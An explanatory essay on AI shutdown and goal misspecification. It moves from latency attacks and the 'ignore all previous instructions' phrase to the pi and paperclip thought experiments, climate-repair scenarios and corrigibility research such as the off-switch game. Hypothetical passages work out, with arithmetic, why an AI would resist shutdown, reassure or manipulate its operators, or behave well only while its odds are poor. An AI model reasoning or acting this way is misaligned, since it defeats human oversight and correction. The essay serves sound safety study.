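*ReasoningBomb* (2026), a paper on similar attacks, includes a screenshot of the public DeepSeek-R1 website spending more than thirteen minutes reasoning about a single input. A delay that long might be useful to a starship crew, but it affects only one conversation, and a large service handles a great many at once.

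Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, that the same increase in work can be harmless in one system and catastrophic in another, depending on how each is built. The effect depends on whether the system has time to spare, whether a cap or timeout cuts the work short, whether a backlog builds up, and whether other tasks use the same hardware. The main defence they suggest is a "work budget" that limits how much can enter a stage that needs a lot of computation. Engineers who follow this advice to protect ordinary services will also make the pi order less likely to work.

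Overloading a computer isn't a safe way to stop the machine it controls, because the machine can keep moving while the computer is busy. Gu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that detects a pedestrian one second late, which may be too late to brake.

The phrase "ignore all previous instructions" did come close to working like a spell on real systems. Early chatbots received their developers' instructions and their users' messages as one stream of text, so a later sentence could sometimes override an earlier one. Developers have since trained models to rank instructions by source, usually with the developer's above the user's and both above anything the model finds on a web page, so the phrase is now much less reliable.

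## When the endless task is the danger

People who write about the risks of AI use almost the same calculation as Spock's to show how a machine could destroy the world. In their stories, computing pi is the machine's final goal and not just an instruction, so everything else, including people, matters only if it helps or hinders that goal.

### Wiener's bottle factory

The worry is older than *Star Trek*. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that a machine must stay under human control because humans made it. Draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice.

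Wiener worried most about speed. He imagined an automated bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. A huge stock of unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought that the sorcerer's apprentice might have drowned if he had needed to look up the charm in his master's books.

Wiener also worried that people might give a machine the wrong purpose. A machine that learned to fight from war games would learn to win by the rules of those games. If the rules didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The modern term for this mistake is goal misspecification, which means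 giving a system an objective that leaves out something its makers care about.

The bottle factory fails the first of the five conditions for a stop order, because nobody knows in time that it has to stop. If the owner did know, an ordinary switch would be enough, since nothing in the factory would try to keep him from using it. Wiener came closer to describing a machine that resists when he compared intelligent machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, and he thought that nobody could be completely both. But he didn't explain why a machine, which doesn't long for freedom as a slave does, would resist being switched off. Later writers explained this using mathematics problems as examples.

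### The Riemann hypothesis catastrophe

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a catastrophe in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", a hypothetical material that does as much computing as possible. This kills everyone, including the person who asked.

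People usually credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the evidence is thin and seems to come from a second-hand report. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, reports that Minsky once suggested something similar, in which the machine takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Yudkowsky tells the story without crediting anyone. The attribution is still plausible, because the idea would fit Minsky's published views. According to *The Engines of Our Ingenuity*, a radio series from the University of Houston, he warned in the early 1980s that we rarely know exactly what we want, and he was most afraid of programs designed to make themselves more powerful.

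Yudkowsky saw two ways the catastrophe could happen and thought that competent designers could avoid both. In one, the AI works on the proof because it wants to help people, but it fails to foresee that dismantling the solar system wouldn't help them. He thought this was unlikely because an AI clever enough to dismantle the solar system would be clever enough to notice the problem, and because smaller mistakes of the same kind would show up in the laboratory first.

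In the other, the designers make the proof the AI's final goal. A person who wants a proof also wants somebody to be alive to read it, and doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. An AI whose only goal is the proof has no such concerns. Yudkowsky thought that designers would need "sheer gibbering stupidity" to build such a thing. But he added that people worried about controlling AI often proposed subtler versions of it, because a single absolute goal looks safer than one that depends on context. By that standard, Spock's phrase "to the exclusion of all else" would be terrible to write into an AI's goals.

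### Pi as a final goal

An AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis would be done once it found a proof, but one told to calculate every digit of pi would never finish. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) imagines AIs with only one final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, making as many paperclips as possible, or calculating decimals of pi indefinitely. He claims that these would be easier to build than an AI with human-like values. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the pi example to a much wider audience.

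The argument that a pi-calculating AI would be dangerous begins with what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a system can use these skills whatever its goal is. Russell (2019), in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives the example of a self-driving car. Making it a better driver won't cause it to refuse addresses divisible by 17.

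Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose main goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also says the thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers would find it easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

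Instrumental goals are goals a system pursues because they help with a final goal. Some help with almost any final goal, so Bostrom thinks we can predict them without knowing what the final goal is. A system computing digits of pi can produce more of them with more processors and disks. It will produce no more if someone switches it off, and probably fewer if someone gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to prevent both.

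None of this requires a fear of death. Russell's well-known example is a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stay switched on because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He was answering people such as Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who argued that AIs won't have self-preservation instincts unless we build them in. LeCun may be right about instincts, but a machine that can plan doesn't need one to work out that it can't finish a job while it is off.

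Bostrom points out that a program able to copy itself may have no preference about which copy survives. It might let someone unplug one machine without resisting because another is still calculating. Its lack of resistance would then be very weak evidence that the operators had stopped it.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's argument that when a system's goal depends on only a few of the many things it can change, it will often push the others to extremes. A system calculating digits of pi, for example, has a goal that doesn't include food. If covering farmland with data centres would produce more digits, it would have no reason not to, and it could starve everyone without any ill will.

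### How much the switch matters

A small calculation shows how strong the reason to avoid shutdown could be. Suppose a system produces 10 trillion (10¹³) digits of pi a day, about three and a half times the average speed of the 2025 record run. At the end of each day, there is a 1% chance that someone shuts it down for good. On average, it will run for 1/0.01 = 100 days and produce 10¹⁵ digits. The expected total is the number of digits per day divided by the daily chance of shutdown.

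| | Digits per day | Daily chance of shutdown | Expected days | Expected digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10¹³ | 1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Twice the hardware | 2 × 10¹³ | 1% | 100 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Half the chance of shutdown | 10¹³ | 0.5% | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Both | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.5% | 200 | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

This system gains exactly as much from halving the chance of shutdown as from doubling its hardware, and halving the chance of shutdown might be much easier. It might take only a reassuring email to the person in charge, whereas doubling the hardware could mean building another data centre.

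The same arithmetic shows when the system would behave well. Suppose it could try something today that would halve its daily risk of being shut down if it worked, but would get it shut down immediately if it failed. It expects to run for 100 days if it doesn't try, and 200 if it tries and succeeds. With a 50% chance of success, trying also gives it 100 days on average. With a lower chance, it does better by not trying. Good behaviour while its chances are poor would therefore be weak evidence about what it would do if they improved.

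The example leaves out a lot. The work per digit wouldn't stay quite constant, and the disks would eventually fill up. The chance of shutdown would also vary from day to day, especially if the operators noticed the system trying to reduce it.

The most important assumption is that the system values every digit equally, however late it arrives. If it valued each day's digits 10% less than the previous day's, halving the chance of shutdown would raise the value of its expected output by only about 4%, while doubling the hardware would still double it. Such a system would have much less reason to care about its switch, but it would still have strong reason to want more hardware soon.

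The calculation also assumes that the system knows about the switch and can affect the chance that someone uses it. It shows why the system would want to prevent a shutdown, but not that it could. Russell goes further and says that switching off a superintelligence won't work, because it will already have thought of that possibility and taken steps to prevent it. A superintelligence would plausibly think of it. But the pi argument can't settle whether it could take those steps, because that depends on what it can reach and whom it can influence.

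### Only a million digits

An obvious remedy is to ask for a limited number of digits of pi. A desktop computer can calculate a million in well under a second, and an ordinary program would then stop.

A system that wants to be as certain as possible of having the right million digits might not stop after calculating them, because programs have bugs and memory chips occasionally corrupt a number. Suppose the system is 99.9999% sure of its answer after the first run. It could become surer by repeating the calculation with a different formula, and surer still by building a new computer and repeating it there. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the system never reaches 100%, and it has no other goal that would compete for its time or the planet's resources. Bostrom makes this point in *Superintelligence* about an AI that has to make exactly one million paperclips and can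 never completely rule out having miscounted.

Yudkowsky had already written in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an AI would prefer to convert the whole solar system into computing hardware even if this added extremely little to its success. The exception would be an AI whose goals gave it a reason to leave the solar system as it is.

He was more hopeful about what he called "once-off" goals, which no later event can undo. Having calculated a million digits is such a goal, but keeping them on file isn't, because someone could delete the file, which gives the system a reason to stay around and guard it. Once an AI has achieved a once-off goal, nothing matters to it any longer, including its own survival. Yudkowsky guessed that it would become inactive, get stuck on some leftover subgoal or act at random. But this assumes that the AI knows it has succeeded. If it were never quite sure, it would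 keep checking.

A small penalty for each check would solve this particular problem. Suppose every check removes 99.9% of the remaining doubt and carries a penalty of one hundred-millionth of the value of success. The first check reduces the doubt from one in a million to one in a billion, a gain much larger than the penalty. The second could gain at most one part in a billion, which is less than the penalty, so the system stops. It is hard to design a penalty that covers everything people care about. A system penalized for using its own computer time might do its checking on somebody else's computers.

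Designers could also tell the system that 99% certainty is enough. It would then have no reason to go further, but also no reason to prefer a modest way of reaching 99% to an extravagant one. Limited goals don't guarantee safety, but they probably make a system safer, since the easiest way to get a million digits is to run a short program and stop.

### Would it keep such a foolish goal?

Ben Goertzel, who has long worked towards human-level AI, objected to the pi example in a 2012 dialogue with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an organisation that studied the risks of AI. He complained that Bostrom gave no evidence that AIs with goals like this would be easier to build. He argued that calculating pi is a simple operation that doesn't need a superintelligence, so a superintelligence is unlikely to have it as a goal. He thought that if someone did build a superintelligence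 with this goal and connected it to the real world, the goal would probably give way to a "less idiotic" one.

Readers of the dialogue replied that many people find pi endlessly interesting, though nobody built them to care about it. These people prove theorems about pi, invent faster formulas and build special computers to calculate it, which rebuts the idea that pi leaves a clever mind nothing to do. An AI that wanted as many digits as possible would have to become good at designing chips and building power stations, and perhaps at managing the people who own them.

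Bostrom argues separately that the goal would last, because the system has a reason to protect it. An AI considering a new goal would judge the change by its present one, and replacing pi with something wiser would mean calculating fewer digits. Humans may find the goal "idiotic", but the AI would have no reason to act on that judgment. Bostrom does list cases in which an AI might deliberately change its goals, such as to convince others that it will keep a bargain, or to save storage space by dropping part of a goal that will hardly ever matter. Neither change would come from realising that pi is a silly goal.

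Goertzel's objection still has some force because it concerns what is likely. Bostrom's argument applies to an AI that already has a stable goal and reasons well about how to protect it. A real AI might go through years of training and redesign before reaching that point, and its original goal might not survive. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that superintelligent agents with essentially any goal can exist, both as mathematical ideals that would be impractical to build and as physically possible machines. Goertzel could accept this and still think it unlikely that anyone will ever end up with a superintelligence devoted to pi.

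He would probably win that bet, but that isn't much comfort, because a goal that drifts away from pi could still become something people don't want.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Russell quotes, has a different objection: a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of the goals people gave it would also understand the problems it was causing them. Russell answers that the machine might understand them perfectly well but not count them as problems, because its goal leaves them out. This is a good answer if the goal is to calculate pi, but a weaker one if the goal is to do what people meant, because a machine that understands what they meant then has most of what it needs.

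### Language models and single goals

Language models don't fit the pi story very well, because nobody writes a final goal into them. Developers train a model to predict text and then reward it for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The task comes later, as an instruction. A model asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis will normally try for a while, report what it has found and stop.

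Before chatbots became popular, Eric Drexler, an engineer who studied under Minsky, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018) that early writers had only rudimentary AI to look at and had to extrapolate from ideas about human thinking. He wanted people to start from the systems that existed. Instead of a single all-powerful agent, he proposed a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited job.

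Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar criticism in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He objected that the classic argument assumes a model that consistently pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models are psychologically much more complicated. He still thinks they could become dangerous in messier ways, for instance by picking up strange ideas or personalities from their training.

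There is some experimental support for this. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks repeatedly and separated consistent errors from errors that varied. A system skilfully pursuing the wrong goal should mostly make consistent errors, but the longer the models reasoned, the more their errors varied. These were mistakes on test problems, though, and it isn't clear that the pattern would hold for a much more capable system. An inconsistent machine can also do a lot of damage.

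Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow AIs through training rather than designing their inner workings. Rewarding a model for succeeding at long, difficult tasks also rewards it for getting round obstacles, and they expect it to end up with wants that nobody chose. In 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that designers would have to be remarkably stupid to give an AI a goal as bad as solving the Riemann hypothesis. He now thinks that nobody, however clever, knows how to reliably give a superintelligence any particular goal.

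Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to have a goal as simple as computing pi, and the argument that it would try to preserve itself doesn't depend on its having a single goal. A system with a hundred different wishes about the future couldn't act on any of them if someone switched it off. But the argument holds only if those wishes persist and outweigh whatever the system has learned about accepting human decisions.

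Amodei's description seems to fit today's models better. They pursue many different tasks, often inconsistently, and usually stop when they finish. But companies increasingly use them as agents that work on one task for hours. This creates a small version of the coffee problem, because an agent switched off halfway can't complete its task. Whether it tries to prevent the shutdown depends on whether it puts finishing the task above obeying the person switching it off, which researchers can test directly.

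## Climate versions of the story

Almost everyone would like a machine that repaired the climate, unlike one that starves people to calculate pi. Three different stories connect the climate with runaway machines. Stuart Russell's thought experiments describe a machine that repairs the climate and kills people in the process. In the film *The Matrix*, people ruin the climate to stop the machines. Some technology leaders predict that superintelligence will fix the climate, in which case one command would end a danger that people have failed to deal with for decades.

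### A machine told to repair the climate

In a New York Times essay in October 2019, Russell imagined a superintelligent climate control system given the job of restoring carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels. It decides that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero. He describes the example in a single sentence and doesn't explain how removing people would restore those levels.

Removing people wouldn't be enough to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. The air contained about 280 parts per million before industrialisation and now contains roughly 430. If everyone vanished tomorrow, emissions from fuel would end, but much of the extra gas would stay in the air for centuries. The machine would still have to remove about a trillion tonnes of it. It would have a better reason to get rid of people if they were using farmland that could grow trees and electricity that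 could run carbon filters.

In a toy example with invented numbers, a machine has two plans for lowering carbon dioxide to 280 ppm. Plan A takes 80 years, and everybody lives. Plan B takes 60 years but uses all the farmland, so all 8 billion people starve. If the machine's score counts only time, Plan B scores higher because it is 20 years faster.

Suppose the designers notice this and add a penalty for deaths. A penalty above 2.5 years per billion deaths makes Plan A better than Plan B, because 20 divided by 8 is 2.5. They choose 3 years to be safe. The machine then finds Plan C, which takes 65 years and kills one billion people.

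| | Years to reach 280 ppm | Deaths | Score for time only | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80 | none | 80 | 80 |
| Plan B | 60 | 8 billion | 60 | 84 |
| Plan C | 65 | 1 billion | 65 | 68 |

The machine picks the plan with the lowest score, which is now Plan C. The designers would need a penalty of more than 15 years per billion deaths to rule it out. They could forbid deaths altogether, but then the best remaining plan might take 70 years and prevent anyone from having children.

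Russell's other climate example follows the same sequence. He has used it in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and in his 2021 Reith Lectures, a series of talks for the BBC. In *What is AI?* (2022), a World Economic Forum interview, he imagines asking a machine to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It finds a very efficient catalytic reaction that also consumes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and people die over several hours. If the person giving the order adds a rule about oxygen, the reaction might poison the fish. A rule about fish might leave out the seaweed, and so on.

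Losing a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen would probably not kill everyone. It would leave about as much as there is at 2,400 metres, and millions of people live higher than that in Bogotá. Losing half would be like moving everyone to 5,500 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. The example works just as well with a loss of half.

Russell contrasts these machines with a person going out for coffee, who knows without being told that the errand isn't their life's mission and that they shouldn't kill the other customers to reach the counter before closing time. His own remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want, and so asks before doing anything that would affect the oxygen.

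### Why the things left out suffer

The pi calculator threatened farmland for the same reason that these machines threaten people. Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that a system will often push the things its objective omits to extremes. In the toy case, the objective at first includes time but not the number of people alive.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this. In their model, people value several things, resources are limited, and a robot's objective includes only some of what people value. If the robot settles on a final state, everything its objective leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If something left out were still above its minimum, the robot could take a little away from it, spend the freed resources on something the objective includes and get a higher score, so it wouldn't have settled yet.

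One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that their squares can't add up to more than 100. An even split gives each of them 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement would raise each of those to about 7.1. If the other two can fall to zero, the total drops to about 14.

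In this example, the total value rises at first and then falls as the system takes more and more from things its objective leaves out. Good early results would therefore be weak evidence that the objective was sound. The eventual harm depends on how far the neglected things can decline, and making air unbreathable does much more harm than making a website dull.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better if they keep revising the objective as conditions change. This is encouraging, but it works only if the machine accepts the revisions.

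Russell's word "often" matters, because some objectives don't call for extremes. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that his claim isn't obvious when a variable only has to reach some plausible value. For example, the Earth's atmosphere held 280 ppm of carbon dioxide for centuries while people lived there. A machine that only had to restore that level, with no deadline, might do it without hurting anyone. It becomes dangerous if it has to do so as fast as possible. As the post's title suggests, it might also be dangerous if it had to keep the level perfectly steady, because forest fires, volcanoes and people would all disturb it.

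An objective can also include everything people care about and still be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1.0, so if it is powerful enough to get what it values most, it crashes the trains.

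A junction with 20 switches would have more than a million settings, and a single wrong value could be enough to make an objective disastrous. This shows that a disastrous objective could pass a demanding test, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise treats a flawed objective as a possible defect, not as a prediction of what a system will do.

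Cross and colleagues recommend machines that don't search so hard for the best option. One design, a quantilizer, chooses at random from a group of the best plans. If the top plan out of 100 is lethal, an ordinary optimiser always picks it, while a quantilizer choosing evenly among the 100 picks it 1% of the time. That is a great improvement, but a 1% chance of killing everyone is still a terrible risk.

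Designers could also reward the machine for acting in approved ways, such as imitating people, instead of judging it by results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that if a system is judged only by outcomes, its designers must limit its capabilities to avoid catastrophe. A machine that imitated foresters wouldn't exterminate anyone, but it probably wouldn't make the kind of discovery people want a superintelligence for, such as a new way to clean the air.

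The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks such stories are illogical. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), a review of Russell's Reith Lectures, quotes his doubt that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. This is a fair complaint about Russell's climate system, which seems to receive full powers from the start. A real project would presumably start with a test in one bay or one valley.

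But small tests can miss large side effects. A trial in one bay would show that the reaction killed fish. It would probably not show the loss of oxygen, because one bay's effect on the whole atmosphere would be too small to notice.

### Darkening the sky

In *The Matrix* (1999), the rebel leader Morpheus explains how machines came to rule the world. Nobody remembers which side started the war, but people "scorched the sky" to cut off the solar power the machines ran on. The machines survived by farming people for energy.

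*The Animatrix* (2003), a collection of short animated films, tells the history at greater length. Machines set up their own country, which soon outcompetes all the others. Other countries blockade it and then attack it with nuclear weapons, but the machines keep gaining ground. Human leaders then approve Operation Dark Storm, in which aircraft cover the sky with a layer that blocks sunlight. The machines keep fighting and win the war.

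Blocking the Sun to cut off the machines' power is pulling the plug on a planetary scale. It fails because the machines can run on electricity from other sources, and because people need the Sun more than the machines do, since crops can't grow without light.

In the films, the machines replace solar power with human body heat, which makes no physical sense. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat and has to get at least that much energy from food, so a farm of people would use more energy than it produced. Morpheus mentions that the machines also have a form of fusion. If so, they don't need the people, and darkening the sky was never likely to work.

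Nobody can reverse Operation Dark Storm either. Spock could have told the ship's computer to stop calculating pi, but the sky is still dark generations after the operation, so the people who ordered it had no chance to correct a mistake.

Nobody seems to be proposing blocking sunlight as a way to stop a real AI. Real proposals to block sunlight are meant to cool the Earth, and in one of them an AI would control the shade.

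### One command to fix the climate

In September 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published an essay about the benefits of AI. Fortune (2024) quotes his prediction that "astounding triumphs", among them "fixing the climate", will eventually become commonplace. The following month, Business Insider reported that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, wanted to commit fully to building AI data centres because the world wouldn't meet its climate goals anyway. Altman only made a prediction, but Schmidt recommended a gamble in which the world accepts more emissions now in the hope that AI will deal with them later.

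On November 3, 2025, Elon Musk wrote that a large constellation of solar-powered AI satellites could prevent global warming by making "tiny adjustments" to the sunlight reaching Earth. His post had nearly 23.5 million views within a day, according to pv magazine India's *Musk proposes PV-powered AI satellite network to fight global warming* (2025). He later talked of "sentient satellites" that could do this for around a billion years, according to an undated news item on the trading site Webull.

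The plan is a form of geoengineering, deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, such as reflecting sunlight or removing carbon dioxide. The adjustments would be tiny as percentages but large in absolute terms. Blocking 1% of the sunlight might eventually cool the Earth by about 2°C. But the Earth presents a disc of about 128 million square kilometres to the Sun, so the satellites would have to shade 1.3 million square kilometres at all times, an area larger than South Africa.

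Gizmodo called Musk's idea "totally misguided", and Business Today (2025) reported warnings that its effects could be unpredictable and perhaps irreversible. Frank Landymore, writing for the technology site Futurism, thought it sounded like the plot of *The Matrix*. Both involve blocking sunlight, but the roles are reversed, because the film's humans do it to disable the machines. Salon (2026), half joking, pointed out that Musk already controls SpaceX and its satellite business, Starlink. This raises a serious question about a stop order, because the person best placed to give it might own the satellites.

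Altman's critics say the obstacle isn't a lack of intelligence. Temple (2024) answered in MIT Technology Review that nobody is in a position to make such a promise and that technical breakthroughs alone can't solve global warming. Friedman (2026), in *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, made the same case with an imaginary conversation set in 2035. After spending $15 trillion on a superintelligence, people ask it how to live longer, more prosperous lives. It tells them to stop using fossil fuels, which will take more than $6 trillion of investment a year, and adds that it is only repeating their own research. The $15 trillion would have covered about two and a half years of that investment.

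Friedman concludes that climate change is a problem of willpower, not information. He is right that governments already know most of what they need to do, but how much willpower they need depends on the price of cutting emissions. A much cheaper battery, or a cheaper way to make steel without coal, would lead even people who would never make a sacrifice for the climate to cut emissions, and AI might help to invent either. Friedman says that superintelligence couldn't solve the problem even if it made nuclear fusion practical. It probably couldn't restore ice that has already melted, but cheap fusion would still prevent a lot of future emissions.

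Friedman's machine gives advice, whereas Russell's climate control system acts. People can ignore the advice, as they have ignored scientists. A machine that acts on its own could act despite their unwillingness, but that unwillingness is also part of what protects them from it. If it can close coal plants over the objections of the governments that own them, it can do other things they object to. The optimists' order to fix the climate is much the same as the order in Russell's story, and they assume that the machine will interpret it as they intend.

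### Stopping a process already under way

People who put a machine in charge of part of the climate might later want to stop it. Russell doubts that anyone could switch off a superintelligence, and in his New York Times essay he compares doing so to always playing better moves than a superhuman chess program. The comparison is a little unfair, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A program without its queen and both rooks would lose to a good club player, and people who kept control of the machine's power supply might have a similar advantage.

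Even a successful shutdown ends only what the machine itself is doing. A catalyst survives the reaction it speeds up, so the ocean reaction in Russell's example could continue after someone switched off the computer that designed it. In his interview with the Carnegie Council (2020), Russell mentions the genie who grants three wishes, the last of which is always to undo the first two. Undoing what the machine has done would be far more useful than stopping it, but an off switch can't do that.

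Stopping solar geoengineering may itself cause harm. The most studied method would use aircraft to spread tiny reflective particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most of the weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had a similar effect. It cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius, but the cooling had mostly gone within two or three years because the particles fell out of the air.

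Most of the particles would leave the stratosphere within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere much longer, and it would keep building up if emissions continued while the particles masked the warming by reflecting sunlight. If the flights then stopped suddenly, decades of postponed warming would occur within a few years. Climate scientists call this rapid warming termination shock.

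In 2007 Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira modelled a severe case in which a programme cancelled all the warming from rising emissions and then ended abruptly. The simulated Earth warmed by 2 to 4°C per decade at first, up to twenty times the actual rate at the time. In 2013 Andy Jones and colleagues compared climate models in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year and dimmer sunlight offset the warming effect for 50 years, after which the dimming stopped. Temperatures then rose rapidly in all the models, but the effect on plant growth differed between them.

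The size of the shock depends mainly on how much warming the programme hides. A programme that hid 0.3°C could cause only about 0.3°C of sudden warming when it ended, slightly more than the Earth now warms in a decade. Hiding 3°C would be far more dangerous. Operators could avoid the shock by reducing the particles slowly, whereas a stop order is meant to end the programme at once. Withdrawing 1°C of cooling over 50 years would add only 0.2°C per decade to any other warming.

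Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that termination shock is also less likely than many people assume, because a few fairly simple precautions would protect a programme against almost anything except the worst catastrophes. The most important is backup capacity, such as spare aircraft in several countries. Since the particles take months to fall out, there would be time to resume the flights after an accident or an attack. This is a good answer for a programme that everybody wants to continue, but governments would have to pay for equipment they may never use.

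Backups are more complicated if an AI runs the programme. If the same AI controls them, switching off one of its computers may achieve nothing. If people control them and can fly the aircraft without the AI, they can switch it off as soon as they distrust it. This would make the switch safe to use, just as doctors can safely unplug a faulty ventilator if the patient has another way to breathe.

If Musk's satellites turned edge-on to the Sun when they lost their instructions, the sunlight would return at once, rather than over several months as it would with particles. If they stayed as they were, they would keep casting shade until they drifted out of position. Either way, the people who gave the stop order would still have to deal with the weather after the controller stopped.

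## Would the machine obey?

A stop order that reaches a machine still fails if the machine prefers to carry on. Simple programs don't raise this problem, because they can't interfere with a stop button and have no reason to try, but more advanced machines could interfere. Corrigibility is the property of accepting correction or shutdown without resisting. Researchers have spent more than a decade trying to define it precisely enough to build it in, and since 2025 they have also tested whether real models stop when told to.

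### Paying a machine to switch off

The usual meaning of "corrigible" comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which sets four requirements for a machine. It must tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it. It must also stay correctable when it rewrites itself or builds other machines. A machine that always stopped on command could still fail this last requirement by building a helper that ignored the command.

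They then studied a single shutdown button as a small version of the whole problem. In their model, the machine acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the machine acts again. If the programmers don't press it, the machine scores points for its normal work. If they do, it gets a fixed reward for shutting down, and the designers have to choose the size of that reward.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose the machine's normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The machine can leave that chance alone, lower it to 10%, perhaps by reassuring the programmers, or raise it to 90%, perhaps by alarming them. Changing the chance takes effort, which reduces the value of its work to 9 points if it stays on. Its expected scores are as follows.

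| Reward for shutting down | Leaves the button alone | Works to stay on | Works to get switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (a penalty) | 0 | 7.1 | −8.1 |
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With no reward for shutting down, the machine does better by working to stay on, and a penalty for shutting down increases that advantage. With a reward of 20, it does better by getting itself switched off. It leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering had no downside for the machine, the reward would have to be exactly 10, and the machine would then be indifferent between preventing shutdown, causing it, and leaving the button alone.

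Soares and colleagues proved that whenever the machine can give something up to make a button press less likely, it will do so if the reward for shutting down is low enough. If the reward is high enough, it will instead give something up to make a press more likely, whenever it can. A machine that seeks its own shutdown could still be dangerous, because if it couldn't reach its button, it might do something terrible so that people would press it.

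The obvious fix, which researchers call utility indifference, is to set the reward for shutting down equal to whatever the machine would have earned by staying on. This fix is fragile. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that the machine might gain slightly from removing the button, because it could use the parts for something else. In the paper's example, if tampering made the work worth 10.1 points instead of 9, working to stay on would score 10.09, while leaving the button alone would score 10. An indifferent machine also has no reason to keep the button in working order.

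Another proposed fix is to penalize the machine for tampering or deception. Soares and colleagues rejected this because a machine that still had an incentive to stay on would look for ways of influencing people that the rules didn't count as deception. They compared such penalties to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. They wanted a machine without that incentive, but none of the designs they tried met all their requirements.

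In the later paper *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Pamela Robinson suggest making use of an AI's wish to be off by giving it shutdown as its final goal. If such an AI escaped human control and could reach its own shutdown button, it would press the button and do no more harm, so the goal would work as a tripwire. Goldstein and Robinson think the risk of the AI manipulating people into switching it off is not so serious. That seems right for an AI that can reach the button, but the designers would also have to keep the button out of reach whenever they wanted the AI to do any work.

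### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Stuart Russell and a colleague looked for a machine that would have its own reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot wants whatever is best for a particular human, but it isn't sure what that is. When it considers an action, it has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off. Or it can defer, which means telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

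Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +6 to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, while the human knows which value is correct.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 10 = −0.4 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.6, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The robot defers because the human's decision about whether to switch it off gives it information useful for its own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot of this kind never does worse by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it does strictly better if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

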